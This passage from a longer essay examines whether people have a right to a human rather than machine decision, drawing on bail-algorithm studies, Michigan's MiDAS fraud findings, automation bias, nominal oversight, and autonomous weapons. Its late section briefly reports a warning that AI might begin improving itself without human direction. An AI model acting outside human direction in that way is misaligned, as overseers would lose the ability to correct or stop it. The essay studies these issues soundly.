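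A right to opt out works differently, because the official starts afresh and has no machine decision to overturn. Its effect on errors depends on how often officials and the machine would each make mistakes in the cases of people who opt out. If officials get 12 in 100 wrong and the machine gets 8, then 1,000 people who opt out will receive 40 more wrong decisions than the machine would have given them. They may accept that risk for themselves if the office has told them about it. But some will opt out in the hope of a lenient official, and taxpayers will bear the cost when they get one. Denise might gain from opting out even if most people would not, because a machine may do worse than usual with symptoms that come and go.

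A reserved domain needs the strongest evidence because officials would decide every case. They would have to be more accurate than the machine across the whole class, or the legislature would need another reason to accept the extra errors. If the law let officials see the machine's answer before deciding, the result might resemble the review of all 10,000 claims.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

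The best field evidence comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm predicts the risk that each defendant will miss court or commit a new crime and recommends release or detention, but judges may overrule it. By law, they must release most defendants while keeping such misconduct to a minimum, which provides a clear standard for assessing whether overruling the algorithm helps.

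A judge might overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more people, without disagreeing about who is dangerous, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. They also had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the researchers could base their estimate on the records of people whom lenient judges released.

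On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overruling it at random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues found that these judges' decisions were fairer as well as more accurate.

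These better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their better results seem to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, becoming more likely to detain other people who posed little risk.

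So some people do notice things that a machine misses, as defenders of the right have said. But a right to a human decision does not guarantee Denise one of the best tenth. The office could let only its most accurate officials overrule the machine, but it would first have to identify them. Experience and political affiliation did not show which of the judges were better, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In disability claims, no later event shows who was right, so the office might never learn which officials are most accurate.

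These results support only limited conclusions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that there is little evidence about when overruling an algorithm helps. It distinguishes three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict well, and better than a judge, but still change very little because judges often disregard it. The review finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

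The tools were not very good either. Six American pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Most pretrial tools in use are older statistical formulas rather than machine-learning systems. Judges who cannot reliably improve on these formulas would probably find it harder to improve on a strong modern system, unless they knew something about the defendant that the system did not.

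### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rough comparison of decisions made with and without people. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. The program decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against people who had not appealed. According to the State of Michigan, the review reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the program had made alone. MIRS News Service reported that the review also reversed 44 percent of the 22,589 findings in which an investigator had taken part.

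Nobody assigned the cases at random, so we cannot conclude that investigators halved the error rate. They may have received the cases with better evidence. An error rate of 44 percent is also appalling. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from an earlier stage of the review, gave a common reason for reversing decisions in which staff had been involved. In 72 percent of these reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income, and its staff had not corrected the mistake.

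MiDAS also shows how much the case for human review depends on how often the machine is wrong. If 85 percent of its fraud findings really were wrong, a reviewer who caught only a fifth of those errors would have reduced the total number of errors, even if she had also cleared every real fraudster. Hardly any system is that bad, but human review is a sensible precaution when an institution has not tested its system and so does not know how often the system is wrong.

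The right to appeal did little to reveal the problem. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7 percent of the total. Most of the people who did not appeal had a good case, since the state eventually reversed about 70 percent of the findings against them. People who receive an official-looking letter accusing them of fraud may not appeal because they don't understand it or are afraid of making things worse.

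### Radiologists who did better with AI

People working with machines can also do better than people working alone. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in *The Lancet*, covering about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that using AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

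A hospital that wants to find more cancers has good reason to adopt such a system. The trial is weaker support for a right to a human decision. It showed that the AI helped the radiologists, but a defender of the right needs to show that radiologists improve on the AI's results. The trial could not test this because it did not include a group in which AI read the scans alone.

AI does not help every professional who receives it. Angelova and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. How people and software share the work seems to matter a lot. Hospitals can find the best arrangement by testing, which is much harder for a benefits office.

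### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. An official may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or may follow the machine's advice even though the evidence in front of her contradicts it. She makes the second mistake if she approves Denise's refusal because of the low score, with the neurologist's letter open on her desk.

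Huq wrote in 2020 that no strong evidence yet linked automation bias to machine learning. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected more evidence. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Many policies recommend giving people explanations of an algorithm's answers, but these can make people trust a wrong answer more. In one experiment, explanations had this effect even though they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

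Judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that early experiments found people both deferring to algorithms and disregarding them. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may disregard it even when it still outperforms the human alternative. Both tendencies are a problem, because an official reduces errors only if she can tell the machine's bad decisions from its good ones. An official who approves everything corrects no errors and adds none. One who distrusts the machine in general will catch many errors but also spoil many good decisions.

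Green thinks people are mostly poor at checking algorithms' predictions, partly because of the task itself. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This is true of many systems, but a reviewer who predicts less accurately than the algorithm in most cases can still know a decisive fact about a particular case, as the better bail judges apparently did. Green also mentions child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many of their algorithm's errors.

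An office could make better use of officials' knowledge simply by having one of them read Denise's file and write down a provisional answer before seeing the machine's. If the two answers differed, a second official could look at the case. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they work with algorithms. It takes longer than checking a finished answer, which is probably why an office under pressure would prefer not to do it.

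Most of what we know about oversight comes from settings very unlike a benefits office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, criticises earlier research for relying largely on artificial checking tasks or on theory. Green leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. The evidence justifies distrust of any office that simply assumes its reviewers are effective, but it does not show that no reviewer could be.

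### Officials who decide in name only

Human involvement is nominal when a person formally decides but in practice approves what the machine proposes. Green found that policies easily allow this. Of 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, 20 restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so they have the same loophole as Article 22. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, which does not guarantee that they will use it well or at all.

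The other seven require "meaningful" involvement. None defines the word, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be free to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information without depending on it. Green objects that freedom to disagree often makes decisions worse, that explanations may not help, and that people over-rely on machines even when told to check them. These objections count against the claim that meaningful review reduces errors, but an official who meets all three requirements and makes a mistake has still made a real decision.

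Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if its human does little more than apply a rubber stamp. One example is the border guard, who has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. When an algorithm flags someone for a search, the guard is free to ignore it in theory, but Wagner thinks it very unlikely that he will. Wagner proposes seven signs by which to recognise such systems:

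- the person has very little time for each case;
- she lacks the qualifications for the task;
- she carries heavy liability if the system fails;
- she gets little support with demanding or distressing work;
- she has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving her;
- she lacks some of the relevant information;
- she has no real authority to change the result, or hardly ever uses it.

The sign about liability may be surprising, since defenders of the right want somebody to answer for each decision. But a person can properly answer only for what she controls. If an official has three minutes per file and her manager disciplines her for every mistake, the office may employ her mainly to have someone to blame. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators,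 and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the chief and the companies had chosen to put it into use.

An official who rarely disagrees with the machine may still be deciding for herself, although European guidance treats frequent disagreement as evidence that people really decide. If the machine is right in 98 cases out of 100, a conscientious official will agree with it almost every time. Setting her a quota of disagreements would make her decisions look more human but give more claimants the wrong result. A better test is to slip some files with deliberately wrong scores into her queue, with no effect on real claimants, and see whether she notices.

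Nominal human involvement does harm even when the machine's decision is correct. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, compare it to the click a phone plays when it takes a photograph, although it has no shutter. Designers call such leftovers from an older technology skeuomorphs, and they call a system that only seems to have a person in charge "skeuomorphic humanity". Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require a paper one. Her presence suggests that a good argument might change the result, but she has no power to make an exception.

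For Denise, such a clerk could be worse than an openly automated system. She might spend her one good morning of the week pleading with the clerk, who cannot help, instead of preparing an appeal to someone who can. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that the public suffers too. Citizens cannot properly debate whether to automate benefit decisions if they believe officials still make them.

They also describe the reverse, which they call faux automation. Facebook's users may blame an algorithm for removing their posts when a poorly paid reviewer did it. If a hidden contractor had read Denise's file and refused her claim, she would literally have had a human decision. But she could not have questioned the contractor, or even known the contractor existed, so a right to a human decision needs to include a right to know who decided.

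### When a hybrid decision counts as human

Most decisions that institutions now make fall somewhere between those where an official approves a system's output without review and those where the official never sees a score. *The right to human decision* warns that hybrid decision-makers will further blur the line between human and automated decisions. A law that grants the right must specify how much of the work the person has to do.

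Someone can be influenced by a machine and still decide. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations led to 30 to 40 percent more lenient decisions in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' behaviour changed even where the predicted risk had not. The recommendation apparently made some decisions safer for the judges, perhaps because a judge who follows official advice is easier to defend if the defendant commits another crime.

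Human pressures can have similar effects. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. We would not say that the voters decided those cases. Similarly, a judge who gives some weight to an algorithm's advice can still decide the case.

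A more useful test is whether the official's own view of the case could have changed the result. One can test this by changing one thing in the file at a time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, which concerns university admissions, proposes to measure reliance on algorithms this way, by checking whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The method works even where nobody knows the right answer, so it would suit disability claims. One could also keep the score fixed and remove the neurologist's letter. If the official's decisions always follow the score and removing the letter never changes them, the machine is deciding. If both the score and the letter affect her decisions, she is using the score as evidence, and the decision is at least partly hers.

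Some accounts of human control require less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions: tracking, which requires a system to respond to people's reasons, and tracing, which requires that we can trace what it does to someone who understood it and could influence it. It also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "over the loop", who sets the objectives and reviews overall results. If a benefits minister understood the software and set its threshold with care, the system might meet both conditions even if the minister did not know that Denise existed. That may be a good way to run a benefits office, but the right to a human decision requires someone to judge the particular case after it arises.

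How much the official must contribute also depends on why we want her there. If her job is to hear an appeal, she needs the authority to change the result and the time to look at the case afresh. If we want someone to take responsibility for Carl's sentence, it might be enough for a judge to study the machine's proposal and sincerely adopt it. If we want officials to restrain a minister, they must be able to refuse without losing their jobs, even if they normally agree with the machine. A legislature that writes only "a human shall decide" has not chosen between these roles, and an office will probably choose the cheapest.

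### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. A system is well calibrated if its training data is not flawed and it meets the common standards of its industry. Huq leaves for later work what the law on fair procedure, privacy and equality would add. The right would apply only where machines are suitable, and Huq thinks they are unsuitable where there is too little data, where there is nothing definite to predict, or where the decision has a moral element. The last exception could be very large, because deciding who is too ill to work also has a moral element.

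In statistics, calibration has a narrower meaning. A system is calibrated if, for example, an outcome occurs for about 30 percent of the people to whom it assigns a 30 percent chance. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. If 60 percent of all claimants qualify for a benefit, a system that gives every claimant a score of 60 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which of them qualify.

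Calibration across all claimants can also hide errors about some of them. Suppose 1,000 people receive a score of 30 percent, and 300 of them qualify. Among them are 100 people with fluctuating conditions, of whom 60 qualify. The score is right for the 1,000 as a whole but far too low for people like Denise. A serious version of the right would therefore require the office to test its system separately for different kinds of claimant, and someone would have to decide which kinds matter. Huq notes that there are several ways to measure how often a system wrongly flags people, and that making one of them equal across groups usually makes another unequal. Choosing which measure to equalise is a political decision that engineers cannot settle by improving the model.

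Relying on the industry's standards could make the right rather weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration. If most companies do not measure something, a company that does not measure it either still meets the industry's standard.

Huq wants people to be able to enforce the right in court. Denise could hardly do so alone. Even a well-calibrated system wrongly refuses some people, so her refusal alone can't prove that the system is poorly calibrated. She would need the results of thousands of other claims, which the office has. Claimants could sue together, as they did in Michigan, but a court approved the $20 million settlement there only in January 2024 (University of Michigan, 2024), more than eight years after the agency had stopped letting the program decide alone. The settlement covered about 3,000 people.

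This is awkward for Huq, who objects to a right to a human decision partly because scattered individuals cannot use it to correct a faulty system. They would find it even harder to use a right that depends on statistics they do not have. Huq could reply that a regulator should enforce it for them, since people can have a right to safe drinking water even though inspectors do the testing. But then most of the protection would come from the regulator, and we need to know when it would inspect a system and what it could stop.

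Green's proposal is more definite and could supply what Huq's lacks. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they improve the results. The public would then review the agency's justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had democratic approval. Under this rule, Michigan would have had to test MiDAS before accusing anyone. The rule would also give citizens some control over the system, which neither an accurate machine nor a conscientious official provides.

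The right to a well-calibrated decision protects part of Denise's agency, since she can do more with her life if the office is less likely to refuse her by mistake. Huq's point that a machine may spare people humiliation also has some support, since users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. But the right does not help Denise if a good system makes one of its rare mistakes about her. She would still need some way to contest the decision, and contesting it is also an exercise of her agency.

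The proposal leaves out the agency of officials and citizens almost entirely. An accurate machine does not keep anyone in practice at judging claims, and it would apply a minister's harsh new threshold as reliably as a fair one.

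## Are some decisions too important to leave to machines?

Many people who would let an accurate machine decide ordinary benefit claims would still want a person to decide whether to imprison or kill someone. They treat a decision's importance as a reason in itself to reserve it for people. But a decision can be important because a lot is at stake, because nobody can undo it, because it depends on a moral judgement, because the state uses force to carry it out, or because a community is choosing its own ends.

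Justifying a rule that reserves some decisions for people requires a criterion that identifies those decisions without assuming from the start that people should make them. The criterion must also give a reason for a person to decide even when the machine makes fewer mistakes.

### High stakes and Lobel's puzzle

When people say a decision is too important to leave to a machine, most probably mean that the stakes are high. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on human involvement most where the stakes are highest, since that is where a machine that makes fewer mistakes would prevent the most harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Lobel complains that the Act contains no principle for comparing the risks of these systems with those of the human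 decisions they would replace.

The puzzle is easy to put in figures. Suppose again that officials get three cases in a hundred wrong and a machine gets one wrong. If each mistake does £500 of harm, having officials decide costs an extra £10 per case. If each mistake does £50,000 of harm, it costs an extra £1,000. In general, let *h* be the rate at which people make mistakes, *m* the machine's rate, *S* the harm that a mistake does, and *V* any value that a human decision has apart from its result. Leaving aside what the decisions themselves cost, people should decide only when

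*V > (h − m) × S*

If *V* is the same for every decision and the machine makes fewer mistakes, we should automate the most important decisions first. Someone who treats high stakes as a reason for human decisions therefore has to hold that *V* rises at least as fast as the stakes. Defenders of recognition respect could say this, since they think people owe it most where a decision affects someone's life most. But then the reason for having a person decide is respect, and the stakes only affect how strong that reason is.

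Huq mentions that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it went back to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes. The residents may have had good reason to distrust the city, but having a person choose where to dig does not help a child who drinks from a pipe the tool would have found.

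Lobel wants the law to recognise "automation rights", meaning a right to demand a machine decision, and a duty to provide one, where machines do better than people. In some circumstances the law would forbid people to intervene. In one of Lobel's examples, the state automatically clears criminal records once they are eligible, so people don't have to apply and more of them regain rights such as the vote. Lobel also approves of the California governor's 2023 veto of a bill that would have required a human safety driver in every self-driving truck. The bill's supporters wanted to protect jobs as well as lives, but Lobel thinks lawmakers should help displaced workers directly and judge the trucks' safety separately.

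The interest theory of rights can accommodate much of this. A patient's interest in an accurate diagnosis could well give a hospital a duty to use a system that finds more cancers. That duty would require the hospital to keep doctors out of the decision only if their involvement added more errors than it removed.

Lobel's best examples are tasks with an agreed measure of success. International aviation rules allow airliners to fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying, and everyone agrees that a collision is a failure. Nobody has a comparable measure for Carl's prison sentence. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Lobel cites a US government figure that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes, but this doesn't show how often a machine in the driver's place would make different errors. Finding that out requires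 the full comparison Lobel recommends, which covers accuracy, how easily people can detect human and machine failures, how fast humans and machines improve, and who is liable.

### Dignity and underperformance

Le Moli (2022), in *AI vs Human Dignity*, defends the opposite view, that the law sometimes requires people to do a task even though a machine would do it better. Le Moli calls this legally required "underperformance", and treats human dignity as a "mother-right", a source of other rights that also limits what governments may do for efficiency.

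The law does contain limits of this kind. It forbids torture, and a government can't escape the ban by showing that torture would work. But most of Le Moli's examples concern surveillance and personal data. Cameras in changing rooms, employers' demands for sensitive information and the publication of workers' ratings may all violate people's dignity. These would be just as wrong if a person did them, for example if a guard watched people undress instead of a camera.

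Le Moli also mentions Britain's automated social security system, which can exclude people who lack digital skills. These people need another way to claim, such as a telephone line or a staffed counter, but a machine could still decide their claims. So Le Moli shows that good results do not excuse every method of achieving them. An argument for a reserved domain would need a case in which the wrong is that a machine makes the decision.

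### Irreversible decisions and the Utah pilot

Whether a decision can be reversed is a clearer test than how much is at stake. If the benefits office refuses Denise by mistake, it can pay her the arrears, although she may have gone hungry in the meantime. A wrongful execution cannot be undone. Contesting it afterwards cannot help the person executed, so for irreversible decisions the right should require any check to come before the decision takes effect.

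But a person's fatal mistake is as permanent as a machine's, so irreversibility doesn't show that the check should be human. Waiting for a human decision can also do permanent harm. A stroke patient may lose the use of an arm while the hospital looks for a doctor to confirm what the software has already found.

High stakes and irreversibility matter more when nobody yet knows how reliable a machine is. A fault in widely used software can harm people in many places before anyone notices, whereas a careless doctor harms only her own patients. This is a reason to use machines first for decisions that do little damage when they go wrong, and to relax supervision as evidence of their reliability comes in.

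Utah is letting AI make some prescribing decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. Nolla Health's AI may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

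How long the trial should last depends on the medicine. Suppose the physician finds no serious mistake among the first 100 patients. A system that made such mistakes with 3 patients in every 100 would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.05). Even 500 patients without a serious mistake would rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 0.6 percent. That is probably good enough for a cream that might irritate someone's skin, but the state would need a much longer trial for a drug that could kill, because failing to detect a rate of 6 deaths in every 1,000 patients would be appalling.

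A boundary based on risk in this way is provisional. If the system keeps doing well, Utah will have no risk-based reason to stop at acne. This is a sensible way to govern a new technology, but people who want to reserve some decisions for humans permanently need a reason that holds even when machines perform well.

### Moral decisions and Huq's limit

Defenders of a right to a human decision might say that machines should not make moral decisions, but this criterion is too broad. How ill someone must be to receive a benefit is a moral question, but so are which patients a hospital telephones first and how long a library waits before it fines a borrower. If "moral" means only the grave or contested questions that a person ought to settle, the criterion is circular.

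Huq accepted a limit of this sort in 2020, despite rejecting a general right to a human decision. The limit was technical, because machine learning was then mainly a way of making predictions. Huq gave the example of a study that used it to predict which patients would live long enough to benefit from a hip replacement. The tools could not estimate how much the operation would improve each patient's life, so they could not determine who should have it first. Huq saw no reason to think that machines could make decisions with an ethical element "now, or, indeed, any time in the foreseeable future".

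The claim that machines cannot give a considered answer to a moral question has dated quickly. A current language model can recommend which patient should have an operation first, weighing pain against life expectancy and taking into account that one of them cares for a disabled child. It can also answer an objection and change its recommendation. People dispute whether it understands any of this, but its answer is often as well reasoned as a busy official's. A limit on machine decisions that depends on the original claim therefore no longer excludes them.

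Nobody can measure a machine's error rate on a question like this, so Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision gives no guidance. But part of Huq's reasoning still holds, because nobody can measure the official's error rate either.

A limit on what machines may decide now has to rest on something other than ability, and one possibility is authority. The earlier objection to rule by experts applies here too, since being right about which patient should go first doesn't entitle a philosopher or a machine to give the surgeon orders. A hospital board does have that authority and may be able to lend it to a machine, as it does to a junior manager. The board would then have to understand what it was lending and be able to take it back. It would have more reason to be careful if hospitals, courts and benefits offices all used the same few models, because the companies that trained them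 would be influencing moral decisions across the country without the authority to make any of those decisions.

Responsibility is the other possible reason to require a human decision. The board can answer for its decision to use the machine, but if Tasioulas's argument about judges extends to hospitals, someone who considered the older patient's own case should also have to answer to her. Authority therefore requires humans to control the delegation, but responsibility may also require a human to judge each case. It is hard to believe that every moral decision requires such a judgement, though the argument for requiring one is strongest when the decision is whether to kill.

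### The duty to judge before killing

State force is easier to recognise than moral content, but the category still needs narrowing, because even a speeding fine ultimately rests on force and few people mind if a camera issues it. Physical force and imprisonment make a better boundary, and we can identify them without first deciding who should control them. The earlier argument that officials restrain the state because they can refuse orders is strongest here, although a minister might be restrained in other ways. For lethal force, there is also a claim about what each killing requires.

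Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heller (2023) reports in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that armed forces had already used weapons with an autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Both sides in Ukraine also had such weapons, but it was unclear whether they had used them without supervision.

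Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, treats this as two questions. Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, first asks whether machines can choose targets lawfully. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and requires that the expected harm to them not be excessive compared with the military gain. Machines may one day do this better than soldiers, whose record Heyns calls appalling. Heyns then asks whether machines should have this power even so, and answers no. One of the arguments runs:

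1. International law forbids arbitrary killing, in war as well as in peace.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether force is really necessary in the case at hand.
3. People have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot pass such an authority to a machine.
4. A person must therefore make a considered judgement before the attack.

Heyns compares a fully autonomous weapon to a mandatory death penalty, in which the legislature orders judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers and human rights bodies think this violates the right to life, even though people wrote the law and a person pronounces the sentence. They object that the legislature decided before anyone had looked at the particular defendant. This is very close to Huq's point that a right to a human decision is really about the timing of human judgement,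 and it gives the reason for late judgement that Huq could not find in ordinary cases.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because a defendant is entitled to a hearing about his own case and an enemy soldier is not. As Heyns acknowledges, commanders may attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces, without establishing that each of them is an immediate threat. A mandatory penalty also depends only on its fixed criteria, whereas a sophisticated weapon might process a good deal of information about the person it could target.

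Heyns also argues from dignity. A person whom a machine kills becomes an object to remove, and cannot even hope to appeal to the humanity of the other side. The people in whose name the machine kills also lose their moral choice over the killing. Human soldiers provide a second barrier to killing, after the law, because they can hold fire even when the law allows them to shoot. In December 1943, a German pilot, Franz Stigler, escorted a badly damaged Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down.

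Stigler's mercy is a reason to value human judgement for its results, so we also have to count the cases where the results are bad. Soldiers also kill out of fear and revenge when the law forbids it. Heller thinks these emotions do far more harm than compassion does good. An army could also program its weapons to hold fire more often than the law requires, though Heyns doubts that the arms market would encourage this.

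### Torpedoes, bombers and Heller's critics

Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that the objections of principle to autonomous weapons would also condemn much of modern warfare, which often involves killing without considering the individual. On this view, an autonomous weapon decides nothing. It applies targeting rules that people gave it, so whenever it kills, a person has already decided to kill. That person does not know exactly whom the weapon will hit, but soldiers have long fought this way. Since the 1960s, navies have had a torpedo that seeks out any submarine within its range. Artillery crews fire into areas where they only suspect that the enemy is hiding. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the individuals it is bombing, and most American drone strikes have targeted groups of unidentified men because of how they behaved.

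Heller also doubts that victims care whether a person or a machine kills them. Someone hit by a missile cannot know which one launched it. Someone who did know might even find it worse to be killed by a person who could have taken pity and chose not to.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics are concerned about a machine taking over a role that used to rest on human judgement, and need not believe that machines decide as people do. Schwarz and Renic deny that programming a weapon is the same as deciding, in the moment, to kill. A soldier who fires into a wood may not know who is there, but he understands what it means to kill whoever is there and can take responsibility for it. They add that the newer systems identify targets from a much broader set of signs than a torpedo does, and with far more autonomy.

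Heller is right that armies have never judged every victim individually, and a duty to do so would rule out most artillery. The reply supports a more modest duty, which is that someone who understands what killing means should judge each attack, knowing roughly where and when it will take place and what is there. Heyns asks only for this and accepts that the judgement need not cover every shot. A captain who fires a homing torpedo at a sonar contact has met this duty. A commander fails to meet it if he releases armed drones over a city for a month with instructions to kill anyone who fits a description, because he can't know who will be in those streets in the third week.

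Heller's most serious objection is that a ban on principle would apply even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. Heller adds that the law of war requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians, so a state that could save them by using such a weapon would have to use it. This resembles Lobel's duty to automate. Heyns would keep the ban even if the weapons killed fewer civilians, and in *Programmed to Obey*, Shereshevsky and Shany (2025) also argue against these weapons on grounds they present as independent of whether the weapons outperform people. Heller thinks nobody can refute such a position, since one either accepts or rejects that avoiding a dehumanising death matters more than preventing mistaken ones. But a civilian who would survive only if the weapons were used would easily choose to allow them.

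But an army could require both a person and a machine to approve an attack. Suppose soldiers would approve 6 in every 100 attacks that the law forbids, and the machine 2. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only about 1 in 800. In practice, smoke or bad intelligence would often mislead both, so the gain would be smaller. The army would also miss more lawful targets and react more slowly, so some of its own soldiers might die. Still, where there is time for a person to judge, the army can have most of the machine's accuracy without giving up human judgement. Where there is no time, as when a missile is approaching a ship, armed forces have long used automatic guns, which mostly shoot at objects rather than people.

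The critics also question whether machines are more accurate than humans. Schwarz and Renic point out that Heller's evidence includes a company's success rate at classifying photographs of consumer goods and a promotional video for a weapons detector meant for places like shopping malls. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) also disputes the comparison between human and machine accuracy. These are good reasons to demand tests in realistic conditions, but they only justify waiting, and machine vision has improved since Heller wrote.

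A more lasting worry is that the human judgement may be nominal. Schwarz and Renic describe the American targeting system Maven, with which an officer can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal attacks. If the window were ten minutes, one officer could approve six targets an hour, and approving 80 would take 14 officers. The rule would slow the killing and give officers time to think, although it could not make them do so.

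### What leaders said in late 2026

Several leaders called for human control in the last months of 2026, though only some of them explained why. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. That was his reason for denying them personhood, but it is an equally good reason to keep people in charge of grave decisions. Because it concerns who answers for a decision, it would still apply however much machines improved. His list of decisions is also fairly definite, and close to the criterion of public force.

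The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a different reason. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his call of 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. That is a reason to keep the power to direct AI systems and shut them down, but it doesn't settle who should sentence Carl, since a country could keep firm control of its AI and still choose to let it pass sentences.

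The American and Chinese statements set a limit on AI but give no reason for it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds is "involved", so it is hard to tell whether an army has respected the limit without knowing the reason for it.

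The statements show that governments with little else in common are willing to endorse "human control" in public, perhaps because the phrase commits them to very little.

### Choosing a community's ends

The last kind of important decision is one in which a community chooses its goals. Parliament does this when it decides how ill people must be to receive support, how severely burglary should be punished, or whether to go to war. The case for reserving these decisions for humans rests on self-government, so it doesn't depend on whether humans or machines make fewer mistakes.

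Predicting a choice is different from making it. If a bank correctly predicts that Denise would agree to a loan, it still doesn't have her agreement and may not start charging her interest. Similarly, suppose a program could predict how citizens would vote on the disability threshold after a month of careful debate. A government that enacted the predicted result would not have let citizens choose, even though the prediction might reflect their considered views better than a real vote would, since many people don't vote and others haven't read the proposal.

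This criterion passes both tests. It doesn't assume that machines are unsuitable, because it excludes a panel of brilliant economists or a kindly foreign government for the same reason. Better machines wouldn't weaken it either. Huq wrote in 2020 that machines could not "(yet?)" resolve the questions of distribution and belonging that make up politics, but whether they can makes no difference if the value at stake is self-government.

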